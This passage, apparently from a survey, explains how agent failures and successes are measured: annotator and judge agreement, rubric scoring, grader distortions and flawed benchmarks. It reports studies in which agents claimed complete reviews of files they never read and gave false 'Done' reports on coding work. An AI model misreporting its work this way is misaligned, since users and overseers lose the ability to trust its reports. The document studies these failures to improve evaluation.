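The value of such counts depends on whether different readers would label the same run the same way. The most influential set of categories comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which studied systems that divide a task among several agents. The researchers read runs without starting from a fixed list of failures, grouped the problems they found, and revised the definitions where annotators disagreed. They ended up with 14 kinds of failure, including stopping too early, checking too little and checking incorrectly.

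Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose two annotators each see a certain failure in 10% of runs. They would agree on 82% of runs by chance, mostly because both would say the failure is absent. If they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or only 0.44.

Percentage agreement between annotators can't be compared with kappa, because kappa can be low for rare categories even when annotators nearly always agree. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which labels breakdowns between developers and agents in real work, reports percentages for that reason.

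| Study | What the labels describe | Agreement between people | Agreement of a model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | 14 kinds of failure | kappa 0.88 | kappa 0.58, or 0.77 with examples |
| Zhao and colleagues | When and why a run failed | kappa 0.78–0.94 | Not measured separately |
| Tang and colleagues | What went wrong | 79% | 84% |
| Tang and colleagues | Why it went wrong | 65% | 72% |
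| Luo and colleagues | First solution and result of the first check | Not reported | 77–87% |

The highest agreement values may overstate how reliable the labels are. Cemri and colleagues' annotators had refined the definitions together, so a newcomer might agree with them less. In Zhao and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels before two people independently reviewed each run, so the reviewers could agree because both had accepted the same wrong draft.

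Agreement can be much lower when a label requires more interpretation. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts judged whether cooperating agents had properly established the facts they relied on. Their agreement was 0.398 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two annotators.

Judge models have similar trouble with fine distinctions. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that models sometimes recognised broad kinds of failure but struggled to identify the responsible turn or tell whether a later reply had repaired the mistake. Measuring self-correction requires both judgements. *MAESTRO* (2026) adds that a judge may count a failed run as a success because the right answer appears somewhere in the record. About 75% of the failures in that study produced no explicit error.

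A judge model can label thousands of runs well enough to compare common, broadly defined failures if people check a sample. Small differences between rare causes are not very reliable. Luo and colleagues used judges for fewer decisions because the official grader determined whether each solution was right.

### Reports that claim more than the agent did

An agent's final report is a poor substitute for the record of its run. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built OverclaimBench from five review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service, and tested twelve models on it. The files for each task fitted within every model's context limit. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

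By this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Their reports were misleading in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. The agents claimed a complete review in 52.8% of the incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and disclosed it in the other 19.6%.

Smyth and colleagues had hidden defects in the files, which shows what the unread files cost:

| What the agent read and reported | Planted defects missed |
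|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 342 of 1,055 (32%) |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 (58%) |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 273 of 650 (42%) |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 367 of 478 (77%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, partly because admissions were common in a task on mathematical proofs where the defects were hard to find. Agents reported 83% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 2% when they had not. The false claims therefore didn't cause the missed defects, but they are harmful because they give the user no reason to look again.

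In another experiment, Smyth and colleagues either required six models to delegate parts of the review to other agents or forbade them from doing so. When required to delegate, agents more often opened every file, but reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading 83–100% of the time.

These rates apply to demanding reviews, not to agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. Still, the results are a good reason to count an agent's checks from its tool calls, because a statement such as "I verified every file" is not evidence that it did.

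### Agents in real use

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from ordinary development work with the records of that work. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported.

They also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. In 56 of these, the agent had treated a genuine edit or a limited check as proof of a broader claim. One agent rebuilt a plugin and tested whether it would start in a simulated version of its host program. The test did pass, in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung when the user tried it in the real program. In another case, the agent's code did pass 225 tests and the agent reported "Done", but it had sent the code to the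 wrong repository.

Some of these claims are easy to catch by comparing them with the trajectory. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a report and the trajectory that preceded it, and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. A detector that used the same model with guidance based on their categories found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

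The measured rate of misreporting depends on how it is defined. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions. This is compatible with the 37% figure, which includes minor false claims such as a wrong count of files.

Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 breakdowns, of which 23% involved inaccurate reports by the agent. Among the 1,504 breakdowns with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself in only 3%, while 91% were resolved only after the developer objected. They counted a breakdown only if the developer objected or corrected the agent, which left out errors the agent fixed before anyone noticed, so the 3% is not the share of all errors that agents catch.

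A pull request is a proposed change to a code repository, which maintainers can accept ("merge") or reject. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, found that agents' pull requests with tests were larger and took longer to complete than those without, but merge rates were largely similar. The tests could still have had value. Maintainers merge larger changes less often, according to work summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), so tests might improve a change's chances of being merged while its size reduces them.

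A maintainer's decision to merge a change is also a rough measure of whether it works. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), 4,274 of 11,048 pull requests from popular repositories were rejected. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* lists failing builds and tests among the main reasons for rejection, along with duplicate requests and reviewers abandoning the request. Better checking by the agent can do little to prevent the last two.

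*VeeReview* (2026) comes closer to the question by classifying the evidence of verification in agents' pull requests and comparing those pull requests with similar ones from people. But it doesn't compare the same agent's work with and without a check, so, like the other field studies, it doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

### Why observed checks can't show the effect of checking

The main obstacle is that agents choose when to check. If they check more on tasks they find hard, checking will look less useful than it is. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and a thorough check raises its success rate by 10 percentage points on both kinds:

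| | Light check | Thorough check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks solved | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard tasks solved | 6 of 20 (30%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All tasks solved | 70 of 100 (70%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

In the totals alone, thorough checking appears to lower success by 20 points. Comparing tasks of equal difficulty would correct this, but records rarely show how hard a task was for the agent. Difficulties during a run cause the same confusion. A stuck agent may run test after test, so a run can contain many checks because it is failing.

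The bias can also make checks look more helpful than they are. An agent that solves a task quickly has time left to check, while one that reaches its limit does not, so checks would be more common in successful runs even if they had no effect.

Luo and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing each first solution with the final result of the same run. The 25.4-point gain is a reasonable estimate of what agents gained by continuing instead of submitting their first complete solution. But continuing included repairs and other work as well as checks. Almost every agent checked, which left too few unchecked solutions for a useful comparison. The agents might also have written more careful first solutions if they had expected no chance to test them.

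Records are more useful for choosing what to test in an experiment. After finding that many failures involved poor verification, Cemri and colleagues added a verification step to one multi-agent system and reported a 15.6% gain in task success. But when Chen and colleagues changed the instructions on writing tests, the number of solved tasks hardly changed. A researcher could use the replay method to rebuild the same first solution several times, let the agent continue with a particular check in half of the copies and without it in the others, and grade every result. This experiment would be more precise because task difficulty and the quality of the first solution would be the same in both groups.

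## Measuring success and failure when the task is fuzzy

Replaying a run many times is useful only if someone can grade the results, and no single test program can grade a fuzzy task. Developers divide the task into parts, have programs grade the parts they can, and leave the rest to people or judge models. They then combine the grades into one score, and how they combine them can determine whether a revision counts as a gain.

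### From a vague request to separate checks

The rental search described earlier comes from *EverydayBench*, by Huang and colleagues. At least three people prepared each task and agreed on every step. They first listed the conditions that any acceptable result must meet, 7.6 per task on average. Some of these cover needs that users don't mention but would expect the agent to consider. For instance, someone moving from Florida to Minnesota needs advice about cold weather.

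They then chose a way to check each condition. Suppose the user can afford $1,800 a month and $4,000 upfront, and the agent recommends a flat with a rent of $1,650, a monthly service charge of $90 and a deposit of $1,650. A program adds up the monthly cost ($1,740) and the upfront cost ($3,390), then checks that the agent's figures match and stay within the limits. Next, a language model opens the listing page that the agent cited and looks for the stated rent and the date the flat becomes available. If the page doesn't load, those claims count as unverified, not as false.

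Neither check shows whether the recommendation helps the user choose. A judge model assesses this by scoring each part of the result from 1 to 5, using written descriptions of what deserves a 1, a 3 and a 5. Its input also includes the findings of the other checks. The final score is a weighted average, and a result passes if it reaches 85% of the maximum and no part scores below 3. If the costs count for 40% and score 5, while the evidence and the advice count for 30% each and score 4, the average is 4.4 out of 5, or 88%. Scoring the advice one point lower would reduce the average to 82%, and the result would fail.

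To test whether this division of labour helps, Huang and colleagues planted 472 faults in agents' results, such as a changed price or a citation of the wrong page. Their full method detected 91% of the faults, and a judge model that gave one overall score detected 81%. The full method also flagged 12% of 120 unaltered claims. They didn't run the simpler judge on the unaltered claims, so part of the difference could be that the full method flags more claims in general, whether or not they contain faults.

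The evidence is stronger for using programs to grade wherever a rule can be written down. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu et al., 2026) gave a judge model the full record of each run and the grading program's code. The judge still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the program caught, such as an action the agent took before getting confirmation. It missed the same 12 when it was also given the logs of the services the agent had used. Two people reviewed these cases without knowing which grader had flagged them, and their final verdict agreed with the program every time.

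Scores from checks against live web pages also depend on when the checks run. When Huang and colleagues regraded the same results 30 days later, the average score fell from 69.0% to 61.4% because the pages had changed. A developer who compares an agent with and without a self-check should therefore grade both sets of results at the same time.

### One result under different scoring rules

Suppose the rental task has eight criteria of equal weight, and the agent's result meets seven. It lacks only a link to the page that confirms when the flat is available. The result fails under all-or-nothing scoring and scores 87.5% with partial credit. It has no score of its own under pairwise preference, because a judge only decides whether it is better than another result. The table shows how four possible revisions would count.

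| Revision | All-or-nothing | Partial credit | Preferred to the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the link and changes nothing else | Gain | Gain (to 100%) | Probably |
| Explains the choice more clearly, still without the link | No change | No change | Yes |
| Adds the link but leaves out the deposit and the length of the lease | No change | Loss (to 75%) | Depends on the judge |
| Adds the link and two pages of padding | Gain | Gain (to 100%) | Perhaps not |

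The measured effect of a revision also depends on the criteria's weights and the pass mark. *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides 100 points among a task's criteria and gives each task its own pass mark. If the pass mark is 90 and the link is worth 5 points, the original result already passes, so adding the link doesn't change the outcome. If the link is worth 20 points, adding it turns a failure into a pass.

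The result would also pass on one existing benchmark and fail on another. In *Claw-Eval*, completing the task makes up 80% of the score and recovering from tool errors 20%, but any breach of a safety rule reduces the total to zero. In the main tests the experimenters caused no tool errors, so every run got the full 20% for recovery and needed only 69% of the credit for completion to reach the pass mark of 75%. A result that met seven of eight criteria would pass easily. It would fail in Koc, Washikar and colleagues' *ShellBench* (2026), a set of 100 everyday tasks in which an attempt must meet every criterion.

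One *ShellBench* task shows how harsh that can be. The agent has to find a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that support its conclusions about budget and timing. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed in only 220. In 518 attempts, the agent's only fault was not naming its sources. A self-check that reminded agents to name them could raise the success rate from 26% to as much as 87% without changing any agent's choice of restaurant. This would be an improvement, since the user asked for the sources, but most people would consider it smaller than the scores suggest.

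All-or-nothing scoring also gets stricter as criteria are added. An agent that meets each of eight criteria 95% of the time, independently, will meet all eight only 66% of the time. The advantage of all-or-nothing scoring is that minor successes can't make up for a serious fault. Of the *ShellBench* attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11% failed at least one safety criterion, and many of those that failed would still have scored well with partial credit.

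Even with the rubric and the results unchanged, moving the pass mark can remove a gain or create one. Huang and colleagues recalculated the share of tasks that GPT-6 Sol passed at different levels of reasoning effort:

| Pass mark | Low effort | Medium effort | Max effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 58.4% | 71.4% | 74.0% |
| 85% | 29.9% | 28.6% | 45.5% |
| 95% | 9.1% | 7.8% | 7.8% |

Going from low to medium effort raised the pass rate by 13 points with a pass mark of 75% but lowered it by 1.3 points with a pass mark of 85%. Going from low to max effort raised it by 15.6 points with either of those marks but lowered it by 1.3 with a mark of 95%. Some of this is chance, because the model attempted each of the 77 tasks only once and a single task is worth 1.3 points. But medium effort may also have turned poor results into decent ones without making many of them excellent. A developer who sets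 the pass mark after seeing the results can report either a gain or a loss, so it is best to fix the mark beforehand and report the average score as well. A flat score can also be ambiguous. Larger token budgets barely raised HealthBench scores, either because the answers hadn't improved or because the rubric gave no credit for the improvement.

Comparing results in pairs avoids pass marks and is useful when nobody can list the criteria in advance. According to Koc and colleagues, the benchmark GDPval uses this method for work from 44 occupations, with experts comparing a model's output with a professional's without knowing which is which. But a preference shows only which result is better. If a self-check slightly improves an unusable report, the revision wins the comparison even though it is still unusable.

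### Checking the rubric and the judge

A judge model can apply a rubric perfectly and still give misleading scores if the rubric leaves out something important. Ye and colleagues had two people review the rubrics of 180 *Claw-Eval* tasks. Of these rubrics, 94% matched the ability the task was meant to test, 96% covered the main conditions for success, and 97% relied only on evidence available to the grader. Most of the problems concerned where partial credit should begin and end. However, the reviewers were doctoral students in computer science, so in the tasks on labour law and clinical pharmacy they may have missed conditions that a lawyer or pharmacist would consider essential.

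The next step is to compare the judge's verdicts with people's. In *ShellBench*, people graded a sample of criteria without seeing the judge's verdicts. Koc and colleagues obtained a reference label, usually from a majority vote, for 278 of them:

| | People: criterion met | People: criterion not met |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: criterion met | 186 | 12 |
| Judge: criterion not met | 16 | 64 |

The judge and the people agreed on 250 of 278 criteria, or 89.9%. The judge marked 71.2% of the criteria as met and the people marked 72.7%, so they would have agreed on 59.6% by chance (0.712 × 0.727 + 0.288 × 0.273). Cohen's kappa is therefore (0.899 − 0.596)/(1 − 0.596), or 0.75.

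The table also shows that people overturned 6% of the judge's pass verdicts but 20% of its fail verdicts. Under all-or-nothing scoring, one wrong fail verdict is enough to fail the whole attempt. If a judge wrongly failed 2% of satisfied criteria, and these errors were independent, 15% of perfect results with eight criteria would fail. Koc and colleagues didn't ask people to grade whole attempts, so the accuracy of the final success rates is unknown.

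Sometimes a judge can't tell whether a result meets a criterion. *ShellBench* labels an attempt "unresolved" if no criterion fails but at least one is ambiguous, and counts it as not passing. Counting unresolved attempts separately helps when testing a self-check, because if an attempt changes from unresolved to passed, the agent may have done better work or only described the same work more clearly.

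How much agreement to expect from a judge depends on how much people agree with each other. The protocol for *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on clinical evidence, reflects this. Physicians will grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them or how the judge scored them, and if several take part, their agreement with each other comes first in the results. *ClawTrack* (2026) and *SLR-Eval* (2026), which grade agents' working process and software specifications respectively, also make it possible to compare the two kinds of agreement:

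| Benchmark | What people and the judge graded | Agreement between people | Agreement of the judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 72 parts of results, from 1 to 5 | kappa 0.64 | kappa 0.63 |
| Huang and colleagues | 90 claims against the cited pages | kappa 0.81 | kappa 0.71 |
| *ClawTrack* | 200 scores for single steps | kappa 0.87 | kappa 0.85 |
| *SLR-Eval* | 852 criteria, met or not met | 89.6% | 89.9% |
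| *The Collaboration Tax* | Whether agents had established their facts | kappa 0.40 | kappa 0.71 |

In most rows, the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The result in the last row is less favorable to the judge than it looks, because the judge was compared with the majority vote of four experts, which evens out differences in how strict each expert is. The judge matched that majority fairly well, but the experts often disagreed about what should count as a failure.

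Other recent benchmarks report higher figures. *Claw-Eval* found exact agreement on 95% of 300 items, and *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) found 96.9% on 732. These figures depend heavily on the criteria. Almost any judge will agree with people about whether a file has a title. But in *ClawTrack*, agreement was lowest on whether the agent had verified its result sufficiently, which a study of self-checking might want to measure.

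Judges also err in different directions. In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), the most common disagreement was the judge giving full credit for a criterion that people considered only partly met. In *SLR-Eval*, the judges were stricter than the two human reviewers, marking 22.4% of criteria as met, compared with the reviewers' 27.7% and 32.3%. A developer therefore can't assume that another benchmark's validation applies to their own rubric.

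A judge that gives the same verdict every time can still be wrong. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers about code five times, and its verdicts were almost identical from run to run (kappa 0.98). That rules out random variation as a major problem, but a judge with a consistent bias would score just as high.

### When the judge is also the checker

Looram and colleagues cite earlier research showing that judge models can favour longer answers, answers in a certain position, or their own output. Ye and colleagues looked for the last of these in 38 *Claw-Eval* tasks, in which an agent advises a simulated user over several turns. Claude Opus 4.6 normally plays the user and judges the result. They repeated the test with other models in both roles and measured how many tasks each agent passed in all three of its attempts:

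| User and judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro as agent | GPT-5.4 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 65.8% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.2% | 57.9% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 34.2% | 47.4% |

Claude came first every time, and its lead was no larger when Claude was the judge. But GPT-5.4 trailed Gemini by 5.3 and 2.6 points under the other two judges and led it by 13.2 points when GPT-5.4 was the judge. That could be favouritism, but each task is worth 2.6 points, so the change amounts to six or seven tasks. The simulated user also changed with the judge, and GPT-5.4 may ask better questions when GPT-5.4 plays the user. The experiment shows that the ranking can depend on the judge's family but doesn't establish why.

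The problem is more serious when the model that grades the results also checks the agent's work before the agent finishes. In the earlier filtering example, a check that accepts 65% of an agent's answers raises its true success rate from 50% to 69%. If the same model then grades the results and always repeats its verdicts, it would pass 65% of the unfiltered answers and all of the filtered ones, including those that are wrong. The measured gain would be 35 points instead of 19.

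A model used as both checker and judge can inflate the measured gain by making the same mistakes in both roles, even if it doesn't favour its own writing. Such repeated mistakes are likely, given how consistent judges are. Different models from one family may also share enough mistakes to inflate the gain, since Lu and colleagues found that models tend to accept wrong answers from their own family.

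The best remedy is a measure of success that doesn't depend on the checker. In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on tasks in simulated everyday apps, with a judge model scoring its practice runs against a rubric. They then measured the result with unit tests that played no part in the training. The model's success rate rose from 69.4% to 81.1% when it judged its own runs and to 85.3% when GPT-5.4 judged them. On a harder set of tasks, the two versions were nearly equal, at 61.0% and 61.5%. Judging its own work clearly helped the model, and this conclusion is credible because the final scores came from the unit tests rather than the model's own judgments.

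For tasks without such tests, a developer can use a judge from another model family or a jury of several judges. In *SLR-Eval*, a panel of nine judgements agreed with each human reviewer better than a single judgement did. But a jury needs good jurors. Looram and colleagues had five large models and five small ones grade the same work, with each group deciding every criterion by majority vote. The two juries disagreed on about one criterion in six. The small models split three to two on 29–32% of criteria, depending on which agent they were grading, and the large ones on 6–12%. The small jury cost about a twentieth as much and may be good enough for watching overall trends, but it is a poor choice for deciding whether a particular revision helped.

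### Tests that pass and work that experts accept

Even a grader that applies its criteria perfectly may not measure what users want. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tests this for code. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They decided whether they would merge each change, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

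Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose changes would be merged 34% of the time scores 50%. With this adjustment, the models scored 24 points lower than they did on the automatic tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. Even after the adjustment, about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

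METR's error bars understate the uncertainty in the size of the gap because they leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure is based on 47 changes, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%. The maintainers also had no working test tools, and the agents couldn't respond to their comments as a human developer would. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

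Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others for breaking other code or failing to fix the reported problem. The mix of reasons affects whether an improvement shows up in the test results or in the maintainers' decisions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of tasks with a passing change rose from 51 to 60 out of 95, but the share that maintainers would merge hardly rose, because many of the newly passing changes had poor code quality. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the number rose only from 60 to 63, but code quality improved and the share that maintainers would merge rose more than it had between the first two models.

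A self-check may change the quality of an agent's work in ways that a benchmark score doesn't show. An agent that reruns the tests until they pass may produce more changes that maintainers reject, and one that reviews its code against the project's conventions may improve the code without raising its benchmark score. To measure the effect on quality, a developer can have experts review a random sample of results from the agent with and without the self-check, but not tell them which version produced each result.

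Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. METR found little sign of this in its sample. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and accepted a change for only one task.

### Sorting failures when the criterion may be at fault

Error-mode analysis is harder for fuzzy tasks because a flawed rubric may have caused the low score. As with other runs, someone starts by reading failures without fixed categories and then groups them. Huang and colleagues did this for 100 cases in which part of a result had scored below 5. They read the judge's reason, the agent's output and the record of its run for each case, and sorted the failures into 11 kinds.

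Their categories are useful for choosing a self-check. The figures below are for four of the best-scoring agents:

| Kind of failure | Per 100 parts graded | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A claim goes further than the page it cites | 9.1 | The page describes one reward for referring customers, and the agent lists several |
| The agent learns something the user needs but doesn't report it | 9.0 | Official figures for software developers also include testers, and the agent leaves this out |
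| The agent never looks into something the user needs | 7.5 | The user wants to buy a cabin and let it to tourists, and the agent doesn't check the local rules on short-term rentals |

An agent could catch the first kind by reopening the page, which is a grounded check. It might catch the second just by rereading its own notes. The third is the hardest to catch because the agent has to realise that a question is missing, and checking the report for errors won't reveal that if every sentence is correct.

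Definitions need rules for borderline cases, and a catch-all category needs to be checked for overuse. Huang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to label all the failures, and it put too many under "other". After they revised the instructions, 111 of the 376 cases labeled "other" moved to the group for unmet needs. The model's final labels matched people's in 92 of 100 cases. If they had built the categories from those same 100 cases, agreement on new ones would probably be lower, so testing the labels on a fresh sample is safer.

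Two people should label that fresh sample independently. Ye and colleagues instead read 100 failed *Claw-Eval* runs as a group and discussed them until they agreed. Discussion is a good way to develop categories, but it can't show whether two people would apply them the same way. A model then assigned each of 648 repeated failures to one of eight categories. The most common, at 21.9%, was acting on an assumption without reading the data the agent had.

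In all eight of those categories, the agent is at fault. A failure caused by an unclear or unreasonable rubric would still have been put in one of them, most likely "quality gap", which is for runs in which the procedure was correct but the content missed what the rubric required. That category holds 17.6% of the failures. Judging by the audit of *Claw-Eval* rubrics, few were seriously flawed, but flawed rubrics would cause more than their share of repeated failures because every agent would fail them.

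It is better to check whether the criterion was clear before asking what the agent did wrong. One test is to have two competent people grade the result from the same evidence. If they still disagree after checking for oversights, the label should be "criterion unclear". A separate label is useful for criteria that are clear but that the agent couldn't have inferred from the request. In one *EverydayBench* task, Claude Opus 5.5 recommended one of three gifts and explained why, but lost a point for not naming a disadvantage of that gift compared with the runner-up, which only the rubric required.

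A task can have a clear success criterion even when the request is ambiguous. In one *Claw-Eval* task, the agent has to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list contains three people called Zhang. The criterion is that the agent must ask which one before it sends anything. Nine of 14 models scored zero in all three attempts, and because the criterion is clear, those failures can be attributed to the agents.

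People may find this distinction difficult, so the developer should measure their agreement on it separately. Kappa is better than a percentage for this because unclear criteria probably cause only a small share of the failures. The developer should then rewrite the unclear criteria and grade both versions of the agent again before deciding whether the self-check worked.

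## How vague success criteria distort the measured effect

An unclear success criterion can make a test of self-checking understate a real gain or show a gain that doesn't exist. The size of the error depends on how often the grader makes mistakes and on whether self-checking changes the mistakes the grader makes.

### Three distortions in numbers

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of good results and rejects 80% of bad ones, and its mistakes are random. If 50 of 100 results are good, it accepts 45 of those and 10 of the bad ones, for a score of 55%. If a self-check raises the number of good results to 60, the grader accepts 54 good and 8 bad ones, for a score of 62%. A real gain of 10 points appears as 7. With a for the share of good results accepted and b for the share of bad ones:

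measured gain = (a − b) × real gain

A developer who knows both rates can divide 7 by 0.7 to recover the real gain of 10. But a smaller difference is harder to tell from chance, so detecting this one takes about twice as many tasks.

Random grading errors distort estimates of the correction and corruption rates even more. Suppose the added step changes nothing, but the grader judges the work separately before and after it. About 12.5 of 100 verdicts will change from fail to pass, and the same number from pass to fail. The developer would report a correction rate of 28% and a corruption rate of 23%, when both are actually zero. A test program that always gives identical work the same verdict avoids this problem.

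The formula assumes that the check doesn't affect a or b. But an agent that reviews its work may also present it better, and a more polished report can hide a bad result. Suppose half of the results are good with and without the check, but the grader rejects only 70% of the bad ones when the agent has checked them. The score rises from 55% to 60%, although the work is no better. With q for the share of good results after the check, and b measured without it, the formula becomes:

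measured gain = (a − b) × real gain + (1 − q) × increase in b

Polish can raise the score even when the check makes results worse. If the check lowered the share of good results from 50% to 45%, the score would still rise by 2 points.

A perfectly consistent grader can also mislead. Suppose a request has two equally plausible readings and the grader accepts only one. The agent checks its work against its own reading, which matches the grader's about half the time. Unless checking turns up evidence of what the user meant, it can't raise success on those tasks above about half. If checking raises the share of results that satisfy the agent's reading from 70% to 90%, the measured success rate rises only from 35% to 45%.

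| Distortion | Good results without → with the check | Score without → with the check | Real gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random grader errors | 50% → 60% | 55% → 62% | 10 points | 7 points |
| Grader fooled by polish | 50% → 50% | 55% → 60% | 0 | 5 |
| Grader accepts one of two readings | 70% → 90% | 35% → 45% | 20 | 10 |

Oracle feedback hides the problem of the two readings. An agent that learns it has failed can switch to the other reading and pass, so the feedback seems to improve the agent's work when it has only revealed which reading counts as success.

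### Scoring errors in published benchmarks

These errors are common. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) applied their Agentic Benchmark Checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in how they graded results, seven had flaws in their tasks, and none met every reporting criterion.

Some of the flaws made agents look better than they were. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its tests varied the numbers in the inputs but not their shape or layout in memory. Other flaws made agents look worse, as in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, where changes to websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks. If 28% of the tasks are impossible to pass, a method that raises the success rate on the working tasks by 10 percentage points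 raises the measured rate by only about 7.

In τ-bench, agents handle customer requests under a company's rules. Its airline section includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader passes the agent on these tasks if it leaves the booking data unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing scored 38%, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. A self-check that made an agent more hesitant could therefore raise its score without helping it understand the ticket rules. Grading a do-nothing agent first would expose the problem.

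Rubrics can introduce the opposite error. Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer (2026), in *Agentic CLEAR*, had a judge model write a rubric for each task using only the task description. In the related benchmark τ²-Bench, the right response is often to refuse, but the rubrics rewarded doing what the user asked. An agent whose self-check reminded it of company policy would lose points under such a rubric for every correct refusal.

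They also measured how often a successful run scored higher on the rubric than a failed one, where guessing would give 50%. On 50 airline runs, the figure was 54% with one judge model and 60% with another. On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, it was 78% and 83%. Fifty runs are too few for a precise estimate, but these rubrics weren't a reliable measure of success on the airline tasks.

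The WebVoyager audit described earlier found that annotators could disagree about the word "book" as well as "high-rated". One task told the agent to "book" a hotel when its author only wanted the agent to find one. Akkil and colleagues also found that developers corrected grading errors in different ways. The makers of the agent Browser Use reviewed by hand only the runs that their automatic grader had marked as failed or unknown. Such a review can correct good runs marked as failed, but it misses bad runs marked as successful. With the 90% and 80% rates above, it would raise the score from 55% to 60% when only half of the results are good. If a developer reviewed failures for the agent with the self-check but not for the agent without it, the review alone would add 5 points to the measured effect.

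Akkil and colleagues rewrote the benchmark with explicit success criteria, and their annotators then agreed 95.9% of the time. On the new version, OpenAI's Operator agent succeeded on 68.6% of tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original. Stricter criteria can't explain the whole difference, because the new version also replaced easy tasks and required agents to use a particular website.

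### Hidden requirements in SWE-bench

Tests for software tasks can also enforce details that the task description leaves open. OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't cover. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests checked fixes for three. The audit included only tasks that o3 had not solved consistently, so these percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark.

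An agent can't learn from checking the code that it needs the name "get_annotation", but it may remember the official fix from its training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't specify, and the model recalled in its reasoning when Django had introduced it. Extra reasoning could therefore raise scores on such tasks by helping a model remember the original fix, but this wouldn't help it fix a new bug.

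OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro. Using an automated pipeline, with a researcher making the final decisions, it judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while human engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. The agents that investigated the tasks could read the code repositories, which helped them distinguish between ambiguities a developer could resolve by reading nearby code and requirements nobody could infer. Models can still pass some broken tasks, such as those whose tests are too weak. The best model had already passed 80.3% of the benchmark, so it must have passed at least a quarter of the broken tasks.

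Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for tests that would reject a reasonable, correct fix. They flagged a task if two judge models both found such a test. Among tasks that people had already assessed, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the others. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro. The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

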